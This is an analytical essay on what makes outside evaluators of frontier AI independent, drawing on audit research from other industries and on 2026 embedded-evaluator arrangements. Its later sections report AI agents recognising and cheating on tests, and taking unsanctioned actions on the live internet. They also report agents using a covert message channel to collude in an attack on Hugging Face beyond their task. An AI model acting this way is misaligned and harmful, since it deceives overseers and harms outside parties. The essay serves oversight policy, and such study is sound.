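The experiment showed that outside auditors do much better when the company they check neither chooses nor pays them and somebody repeats their measurements. It didn't show whether outsiders do better than insiders, because all the auditors were outsiders and nobody compared their reports with measurements by the plants' own staff.

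The Gujarat findings also count against the claim in the body of *Safe before sale* that "accredited" third parties do better. The regulator had accredited the auditors under both the old rules and the new ones. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every system they surveyed where a company chooses and pays its own third-party auditor, but the Gujarat findings show that accreditation may achieve little.

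Stein and Dunlop could classify the auditors under the old rules as second parties, because the plants controlled their conclusions. But if auditors no longer count as third parties whenever their reports prove false, the claim that third parties do better is true by definition and can't help a regulator decide in advance whom to trust. The regulator would need to look at who chose the auditor, who paid, and who checked the work.

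### Comparisons of self-reports with outsiders' reports

A study testing whether outsiders assess better than insiders would ideally have both assess the same thing, then check who was right. Research on tax comes fairly close. Raji and colleagues cite studies finding that people comply with tax law far more when banks and employers report their income to the US tax authority than when they report it themselves. Researchers found a similar effect among small businesses.

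Most evaluators know less than the outsiders in those studies, because an employer knows exactly what it paid. Raji and colleagues point out that third-party reporting works best when the third parties have high-quality information. An evaluator with two weeks of black-box access to a frontier model knows much less about the model than an employer knows about its payroll. The tax results are therefore stronger evidence for outside reporting by people who already know the facts than for reporting by people who have to discover them.

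There is much more evidence from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues for the medical research organisation Cochrane, reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

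The reviewers also checked the studies for common weaknesses, such as poor randomization. Manufacturers' studies were no worse on most of these and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment), so these weaknesses didn't explain the difference. A company can run a trial well and still favour its product by comparing it with a weak rival or describing the results generously. A frontier AI developer could favour its own model in similar ways.

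The review compares sources of money more than it compares employees with outsiders, because many doctors who run trials for a drug company work at independent hospitals. The reviewers also did not know the true effect of each drug. Companies may sponsor trials mainly of products they already have reason to think will work, in which case some of the difference in results would reflect better drugs. Still, the consistent direction of the results makes it hard to believe that a sponsor's interests have no influence.

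The cleanest comparison comes from baseball cards, where the stakes are lowest. *The value of assurance service* compared pairs of similar cards on eBay, one graded by an outside party and the other described only by its seller. Bidders were willing to pay more for the graded card. This shows that buyers trusted the graders more than the sellers, but not that the grades were correct.

### Comparisons of outsiders with other outsiders

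Most of the remaining research compares the performance of different outside auditors. In the largest study, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers in global supply chains. Raji and colleagues report that auditors in the study were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before, and that teams with more training found significantly more violations.

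The number of violations in a report thus depended partly on who had visited, so a buyer who compared two factories by their audit reports might really be comparing two audit teams. But the study counted the violations auditors recorded, which measures their strictness more directly than their accuracy. If a well-trained team records twelve violations where another would have recorded eight, the extra four are probably real, since training should help auditors notice violations, but confirming this would require inspecting the factory again.

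Audits by well-known firms can fail too. Raji and colleagues describe an analysis of how PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest accountancy firms, monitored factories. The analysis found that the firm's auditors had missed several major violations. The researcher blamed this partly on factory managers, who had screened the information and interviews that the outside auditors received. The firm also kept its audits confidential, so other researchers and campaign groups couldn't check them.

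The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The board can inspect most of these auditors. Those it can't inspect typically audit foreign companies with shares listed in the United States. Raji and colleagues cite research by Lamoreaux which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't.

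Stein and Dunlop cite the same study elsewhere to show that audits improve when both regulators and auditors have access to information. It supports their proposal better than any of the four works they cite for "consistently proven". The companies chose and paid the auditors in both groups, but a public body could examine the work of only one group. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since the board didn't decide at random which auditors it could inspect. Even so, the result fits well with the findings from Gujarat, where auditors also knew that somebody might check their measurements.

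Studies of bond ratings and vehicle tests also suggest that outside evaluators are lenient with customers who choose them. None of this research provides much evidence about how well the customers would have assessed themselves.

### Studies that found little or no advantage

Some research has not found the expected benefits of independence. Financial auditors may be tempted to please a client who might buy other services from them, and Raji and colleagues cite several studies in which that seemed to happen. But they also cite Bedford and colleagues, who found that the chance to sell other services had no effect on the quality of the reports that accountancy firms write for companies facing a takeover.

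Replacing a familiar auditor has also had mixed results. One study found few benefits when accountancy firms changed the partner in charge of an audit, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after the change. This suggests the new partners found some old errors. A new auditor is less attached to the client but also knows less about it, and the two effects may cancel out.

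Formal qualifications have also done less than hoped. Several studies found that the strictness of licensing rules made no meaningful difference to the quality of accountants. In *Unregulated Markets for Audit Services*, Jamal and Sunder found that accountancy firms that began certifying websites' privacy practices had weaker standards than competitors from outside the profession, and complied with them less well. Training does seem to help, as the results for food inspectors and supply-chain auditors show, so a licence may be a poor measure of skill.

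*Regulation, Competition and Independence in a Certification Society*, an earlier paper from the same line of research, found little sign that baseball card graders compete by giving generous grades. Customers were willing to pay more for stricter grading, and they earned more from it even after paying the fee. The market is an exception because it has the features that undermined audits in Gujarat: graders compete for customers, no regulator requires them to be independent, and the leading firms sell other services too.

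The difference is probably who uses the result. A card's owner needs a grade that buyers will believe, so a grade from a notoriously soft grader is worth little. A factory owner in Gujarat only needed a report that would keep the regulator away, and a false one worked as well as a true one. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can keep auditors honest in some markets, particularly those with only a few large firms, but add that even in the United States, reputation hasn't been enough without regulatory oversight.

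It isn't clear which case frontier AI resembles more. A bank choosing between two models might pay extra for one that a strict evaluator had approved, as collectors do for strictly graded cards. But the bank mainly cares about harm to itself, so it has less reason to pay for strict evaluation if the danger is that the model will help a stranger attack somebody else. The developer may then only want a report that satisfies the law.

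Public inspectors don't always do well either. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of restaurant grading in ten US jurisdictions that found inflated and inconsistent grades. The grading scheme also drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body with no obvious reason to flatter the companies, tested facial recognition systems without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups of people. It began to do so after an outside audit, Gender Shades, exposed the problem. It then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

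### The verdict on "consistently proven"

The table sorts the main comparisons by who was compared with whom.

| Evidence | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax research | Taxpayers' own reports with reports from employers and banks | Tax compliance | Better with outside reports |
| Cochrane review | Manufacturers' sponsorship with other sponsorship | Favourable findings | More common with manufacturers' sponsorship |
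| *The value of assurance service* | Sellers' word with outside grades | Price | Higher with a grade |
| Duflo and colleagues | Outside auditors under old and new rules | Accuracy and pollution | Better under new rules |
| Short, Toffel and Hugill | Outside auditors with different training and past contact | Violations recorded | More with training and without past contact |
| Causholli and colleagues | Outside auditors with and without likely future sales | Audit quality | Worse with likely sales |
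| Lamoreaux | Outside auditors that a regulator could and couldn't inspect | Audit quality | Better where it could inspect |
| Bedford and colleagues | Outside experts with more and less chance of other sales | Report quality | No difference |

Three of these eight lines of evidence compare something like self-assessment with something like outside assessment. All three favour outsiders or cast doubt on interested parties, but none compares how accurately insiders and outsiders judged the safety of the same product. The other five compare outsiders with one another. Four found that auditors did better when they were more independent, better trained or easier to check, and one found no difference.

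"Proven" is too strong for the claim that third parties do better than first parties, because hardly anyone has tested it directly. "Consistently" is wrong even for the better-supported claim that independence improves audits, given Bedford and colleagues' result and the mixed evidence in Tepalagul and Lin's review. "Across industries" is more defensible, since the studies range from pollution to accounting, though Raji and colleagues warn that their own survey is selective and mainly about the United States. Researchers may also be drawn to audit markets that people already distrust. Everyone involved in the Gujarat audits thought the audits were unreliable before the experiment began, so auditors elsewhere may not be as dishonest.

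The research does support the narrower claim that outside auditors tend to report more truthfully when the company they check doesn't choose or pay them and somebody competent can check their work. This gives some support to Stein and Dunlop's proposal that regulators examine evidence themselves, since a regulator who repeats some of an evaluator's tests is doing what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It gives less support to a law that only requires developers to hire a third party. Gujarat had such a law, with certified auditors and penalties for false reports, but auditors still reported that nearly all of its factories' dust readings were within the limit when most were over it.

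## What makes an outside evaluator independent

Under Gujarat's old rules, the plants could choose their auditors, pay them and replace them. How well an outside evaluator can keep control of its methods and conclusions depends on its relations with the company it checks. Six things matter:

- selection: who picks the evaluator, and who can replace it;
- payment: who pays, and whether the amount depends on the result;
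- scope: who decides what the evaluator examines, and with what access;
- publication: who decides what outsiders may read;
- other business: what else the evaluator sells to the company, or hopes to sell;
- consequences: what happens to an evaluator who finds fault.

### Who pays: bond ratings

In an auditee-pays model, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Whether this makes evaluators lenient is hard to test, because companies that pay their evaluators may differ in other ways from companies that don't. The history of bond ratings allows a comparison with unusually few such differences.

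A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

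Until 1974, S&P charged investors and rated bonds lower than Moody's did. Once it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, since it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. If it had simply relaxed its standards, its ratings of other bonds should have risen as well.

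The study shows that who pays influences ratings, but not whether the higher or lower ratings were right, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. It also doesn't fully separate the effect of being paid by issuers from the effect of being chosen by them, because an issuer who pays for a rating can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

### Who chooses: vehicle tests

That threat is easier to see in vehicle testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State. The state required the tests, but drivers chose the station and paid for the test.

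Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, so being strict lost them more business. The researchers didn't randomly assign competitors to stations or retest the cars, so the pass rates are indirect evidence of cheating. But leniency explains the two findings together much better than, say, cleaner cars in towns with many garages would.

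The state also restricted what stations could charge. Bennett and colleagues argue that this makes leniency more tempting, because a station that can't offer a lower price has to attract drivers some other way. Fixed fees are often proposed as a way to make auditors independent, but in New York they may have made stations more lenient because drivers could still choose the station.

Brundage and colleagues want the number of AI audit providers to grow quickly without a loss of quality. More providers would help with the shortage of skilled people, but if developers choose among them, they would also have more chances to find a lenient one.

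A developer can benefit from choosing even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it. If the developer hires five evaluators whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes the model is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A developer that hires several outside evaluators can publish the most favorable report and ignore the rest. Suppose evaluators err independently, each passing a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, and a reader starts out thinking the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If the developer hired only one evaluator, a pass should raise the reader's confidence that the model is safe to 90%. If the developer could have picked the best of five reports, a pass should raise it only to about 71%.

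Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Developers could also register each evaluation publicly before it begins, so that readers would know if any reports went unpublished.

### What the evaluator examines: PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants. EU law required it to get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to check medical devices. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, and in 1997 PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

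TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Meanwhile, PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French regulators found the fraud when they inspected the factory in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

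The case doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and an unbiased inspector could have missed the fraud just as easily by announcing every visit and reading only the documents PIP had prepared. The delivery notes might have revealed the fraud, because PIP couldn't have been buying enough medical gel for the implants it sold.

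In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test medical devices or examine business records. They had to investigate further only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. In the same year the EU adopted a new regulation on medical devices, which requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test samples during it. The regulation expanded the required checks, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

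An AI evaluator who accepts a developer's description of the model is in a position similar to TÜV Rheinland's. She may test a model honestly and well without knowing whether the company's own staff use a different version with fewer safeguards. To find out, she needs records that the developer didn't prepare for her.

Legislators can also set too narrow a scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

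### Remedies and their costs

If evaluators are assigned at random, a company can't choose its own, so an evaluator gains nothing by pleasing it. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate certain complex securities. The final law left the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which studied the idea but didn't create the board. The main difficulty for frontier AI is that few organisations can do the work, and they have different skills. If a lottery assigned biologists to examine a system for monitoring AI agents, their report would be independent but of little use. A lottery among the groups qualified for each subject would be more sensible, once there are several of them.

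Developers can pay into a central fund that somebody else uses to hire the evaluators, so the companies being evaluated don't choose who evaluates them. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic itself thinks long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". If contributions are voluntary, an unhappy developer can stop paying, so a reliable fund probably needs a compulsory levy. A central fund also creates a reason to try to influence whoever runs it.

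Fixed fees prevent a company from offering more for a more favorable report. But a fee below the cost of proper work encourages auditors to skip some of it, as the cheap audits in Gujarat show. A fixed fee also gives an evaluator no financial reason to spend an extra week on a suspicious result. And, as in New York, it does little for independence while companies can still choose their evaluators.

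Rotation limits how long an evaluator and a company have to grow used to each other. US law requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to step down after five years. But Gujarat's old rules limited auditors to three years at a plant, and the reports were still false. Studies of partner rotation have found mixed results. A new evaluator also has to learn a developer's systems from scratch. Replacing a few team members at a time would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole organisation.

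Cooling-off periods are meant to stop evaluators from favouring a company they hope to work for. In the United States, an accountancy firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles. In a small field, this would temporarily exclude some of the best-qualified evaluators, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for a developer.

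### An auditor of auditors

All these remedies change who hires the evaluator or on what terms. Alternatively, companies can choose and pay their own auditors, and an overseer can check the auditors' work afterwards, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does in the United States. Congress funds the board through a levy on listed companies and brokers, and its 2025 budget was about $400 million.

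Later research gives some support to Lamoreaux's finding that auditors did better work when the board could inspect them. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), DeFond and Lennox studied audits of the controls that companies use to prevent errors in their accounts. When the board's inspectors reported more faults in an accountancy firm's audits of these controls, the firm later gave more companies a failing opinion.

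DeFond and Lennox found that when auditors failed more companies after being criticized, the additional failing opinions went to companies whose accounts did contain misstatements, so the auditors had apparently become more accurate and not just stricter. Audit fees also rose, presumably because better audits took more work.

The board's inspections also seem to have increased investors' trust in companies' reported figures. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies that the inspections began to affect at different times. It reports that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings once the inspections had started.

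Some audits are still poor despite inspections. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors concentrate on riskier ones. Auditors can try to find out what the overseer will check. The accountancy firm KPMG hired former board employees, who helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

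Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit overseer for AI auditors. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. The results from accounting are encouraging because they didn't require companies to stop paying their own auditors. But the board's inspectors compare each audit with detailed standards that accountants developed over decades. An AI overseer would have fewer standards to apply, so it would probably have to repeat some of the tests to judge whether an auditor had done them well.

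### The conditions evaluators asked for

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

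1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects specific interests such as security. They can also speak directly to the board.
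4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The conditions deal well with scope, publication and consequences, but they are weaker on selection because developers would still choose which organisations to admit. The conditions also let developers pay evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. New York's testing stations charged drivers whether or not the car passed, but they still had a reason to pass it because a satisfied driver might return.

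### Anthropic's evaluators

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

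Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, which seems to break the letter's condition on other business. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client. But it earns money by helping companies use AI, so a damaging report on Anthropic's models could hurt Accenture's sales.

METR, the non-profit that investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six members, with office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own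 risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

METR has personal ties to the industry. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong. Disclosure, cooling-off periods and keeping people off cases that involve their families would help more than a central fund, which wouldn't remove such ties.

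#### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry information to rivals. One of the two people said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

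Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major redactions.

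Anthropic's answer partly confirms the story, because a right to approve reports is editorial control. The company has since described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

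A trial period is reasonable for access, since a new evaluator might handle secrets carelessly. A trial period for publication is harder to justify, because an evaluator that hopes for promotion to a higher tier has a reason to soften criticism in its first reports.

### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had between them announced the following work:

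| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | No access to model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model tests, red-teaming and checks of safeguards | Less access and fewer publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | OpenAI selects which staff it may interview |
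| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says the agreements let evaluators see some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it examines. But Apollo's team has only four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. thezvi notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contracting, which would make Goodfire a second party in the terms used here.

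Many researchers said that this fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

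Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the evaluators' teams. This power matters even if OpenAI never rejects anyone, because an evaluator may avoid proposing someone the company dislikes. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer.

### What happens to people who find fault

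Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni, who denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, said a manager had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

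OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to outside evaluators.

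Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to discuss individual employees in public, but its silence means that nobody can check its account. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage the remaining staff from talking to evaluators, because an employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe.

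The open letter asks for candid conversations with staff, but its condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators. Employees need protection too, starting with written rules on what they may tell an evaluator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. That instruction is clearer than a list of approved contacts, but staff will probably judge it by how the company treats the first employee whose candour embarrasses it.

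Even an evaluator with its own funding depends on developers' goodwill for future access, so it has reason to be cautious without being threatened. METR and Redwood Research stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and said that, beyond the redacted material, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

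### Keeping secrets without hiding findings

Developers have secrets worth protecting, but readers may need the same information to judge a risk. It is therefore useful to ask whether a developer could use a restriction on disclosure to hide an unfavourable finding without readers noticing.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 3 of 40 hacking exercises, and an outside evaluator finds that it solved 9. If the developer asked her to leave out the working attacks, the names of vulnerable companies and the design of its monitoring software, readers would still learn that the developer's figure was too low. But if the developer could remove her figure, or make her call the difference "minor", the report would lose most of its value.

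Several restrictions pass this test:

- The two sides agree on narrow categories of secret before the work starts, and the evaluator can say publicly when a redaction weakens her conclusion.
- The developer gets a fixed period to repair a vulnerability before she publishes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings. The period needs a firm end date, or a slow repair becomes a way to suppress the report.
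- Another outsider compares the full text with the redacted one. METR did this for Anthropic's pilot risk report when METR reviewed both versions and commented publicly on the redactions.
- The evaluator limits which of its own staff see the material. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and METR's team inside Anthropic keeps its work from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company.

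An evaluator isn't independent if the developer has the right to approve the whole report, because readers can't know what an earlier draft contained. The evaluator also isn't independent if it is barred from publishing anything "confidential" and the developer alone decides what that word covers.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI falls in between. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but readers won't learn what the employee said. The rule would do little harm if Apollo could find the answer in OpenAI's records, but more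 if OpenAI has withheld those too.

Some ways of preventing leaks also make evaluators less independent. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer may be harmless while an evaluator reads source code, but an employee being interviewed is unlikely to criticise her manager in front of an observer. A ban on working for competitors simultaneously protects secrets, but it leaves the evaluator dependent on a single company for access and perhaps for income.

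Redactions in the public report needn't apply to every reader. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the developer's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with its own duty of confidentiality could then see the working attacks and the withheld records, and judge whether the secrets needed protecting.

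## What outside evaluation of frontier models has achieved so far

In Gujarat, a chimney's dust reading was either above or below the legal limit, and an engineer could measure the same chimney again two weeks later. Lessons from pollution, accounting and bond ratings apply to frontier AI only to the extent that its evaluators can similarly compare a result with a clear limit and repeat the measurement.

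### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

If a model solves 9 of 40 hacking exercises, an evaluator can't say that it failed, because nobody has settled how many would be too many. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reported that the field had no agreed terminology or set of methods, and that evaluations alone couldn't determine whether a model was safe. Developers' safety frameworks haven't supplied an agreed pass mark either, and some lack numerical thresholds.

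Tests also go out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had done so in all 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. The test can now distinguish the strongest models only by their speed and cost.

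The institute had help from a security company and from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but the test still contained a mistake. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no staff or AI system responding to the attack. The result is impressive anyway, but it doesn't show that the same models could break into a well-defended company's network.

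A model's result on the same test can change if the evaluator spends more on computing power, whereas a chimney's dust emissions don't depend on the pollution inspector's budget. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable agents appeared and how fast the frontier seemed to be advancing.

Another difference from financial auditing is that the people who know most about testing frontier models often work for the developers, whereas an accountancy firm can know more about auditing than its client does. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal. There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in several developers' cards. The count leaves out evaluations that developers didn't cite, so it is a better measure of whose evidence developers rely on than of how much testing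 outsiders do.

Outsiders may still know more about a particular danger, such as explosives or attacks on power grids. They also have to test more than a model's answers to questions. Reuel told NPR that moving from a single model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation that affect the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

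The lessons about incentives should apply to AI evaluation, because they concern people. An evaluator who hopes for repeat business has the same reason to please a developer as a garage in New York has to please a driver. Back-checks should work too, and are easier in one respect, because an evaluator can rerun the same model under the same settings, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But a back-check can only show whether the developer reported its score honestly, not whether the score measures danger.

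### Products that recognise a test

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from diesel cars as they drove on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, one of them up to 35 times the limit, although both had passed the official laboratory test. Volkswagen had installed software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't reflect how much the cars emitted on the road.

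A frontier model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even without being programmed to. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, and a simulated company often looks slightly unrealistic. In one experiment, AISI put an agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform and took some measures to hide the location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

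A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. It may behave better, as Volkswagen's cars were programmed to do in emissions tests, or it may try to exploit the scoring because it treats the test as a game. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. Cheating can raise a model's score if it finds a loophole, or lower the score if it wastes time looking for one.

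The researchers exposed Volkswagen by testing its cars on the road instead of in the laboratory. The closest equivalent for AI is to study what models do in ordinary use, but the developer holds those records. Evaluators can also make their tests more realistic, though this can put people outside the test at risk. In a separate incident in 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

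### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks with an automated scorer. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Faults in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, the agents assigned those tasks found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

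METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose site many researchers use to share models and data. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

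#### Access and payment

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI. They received the messages and about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators needed the models because they couldn't read so many long transcripts themselves and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

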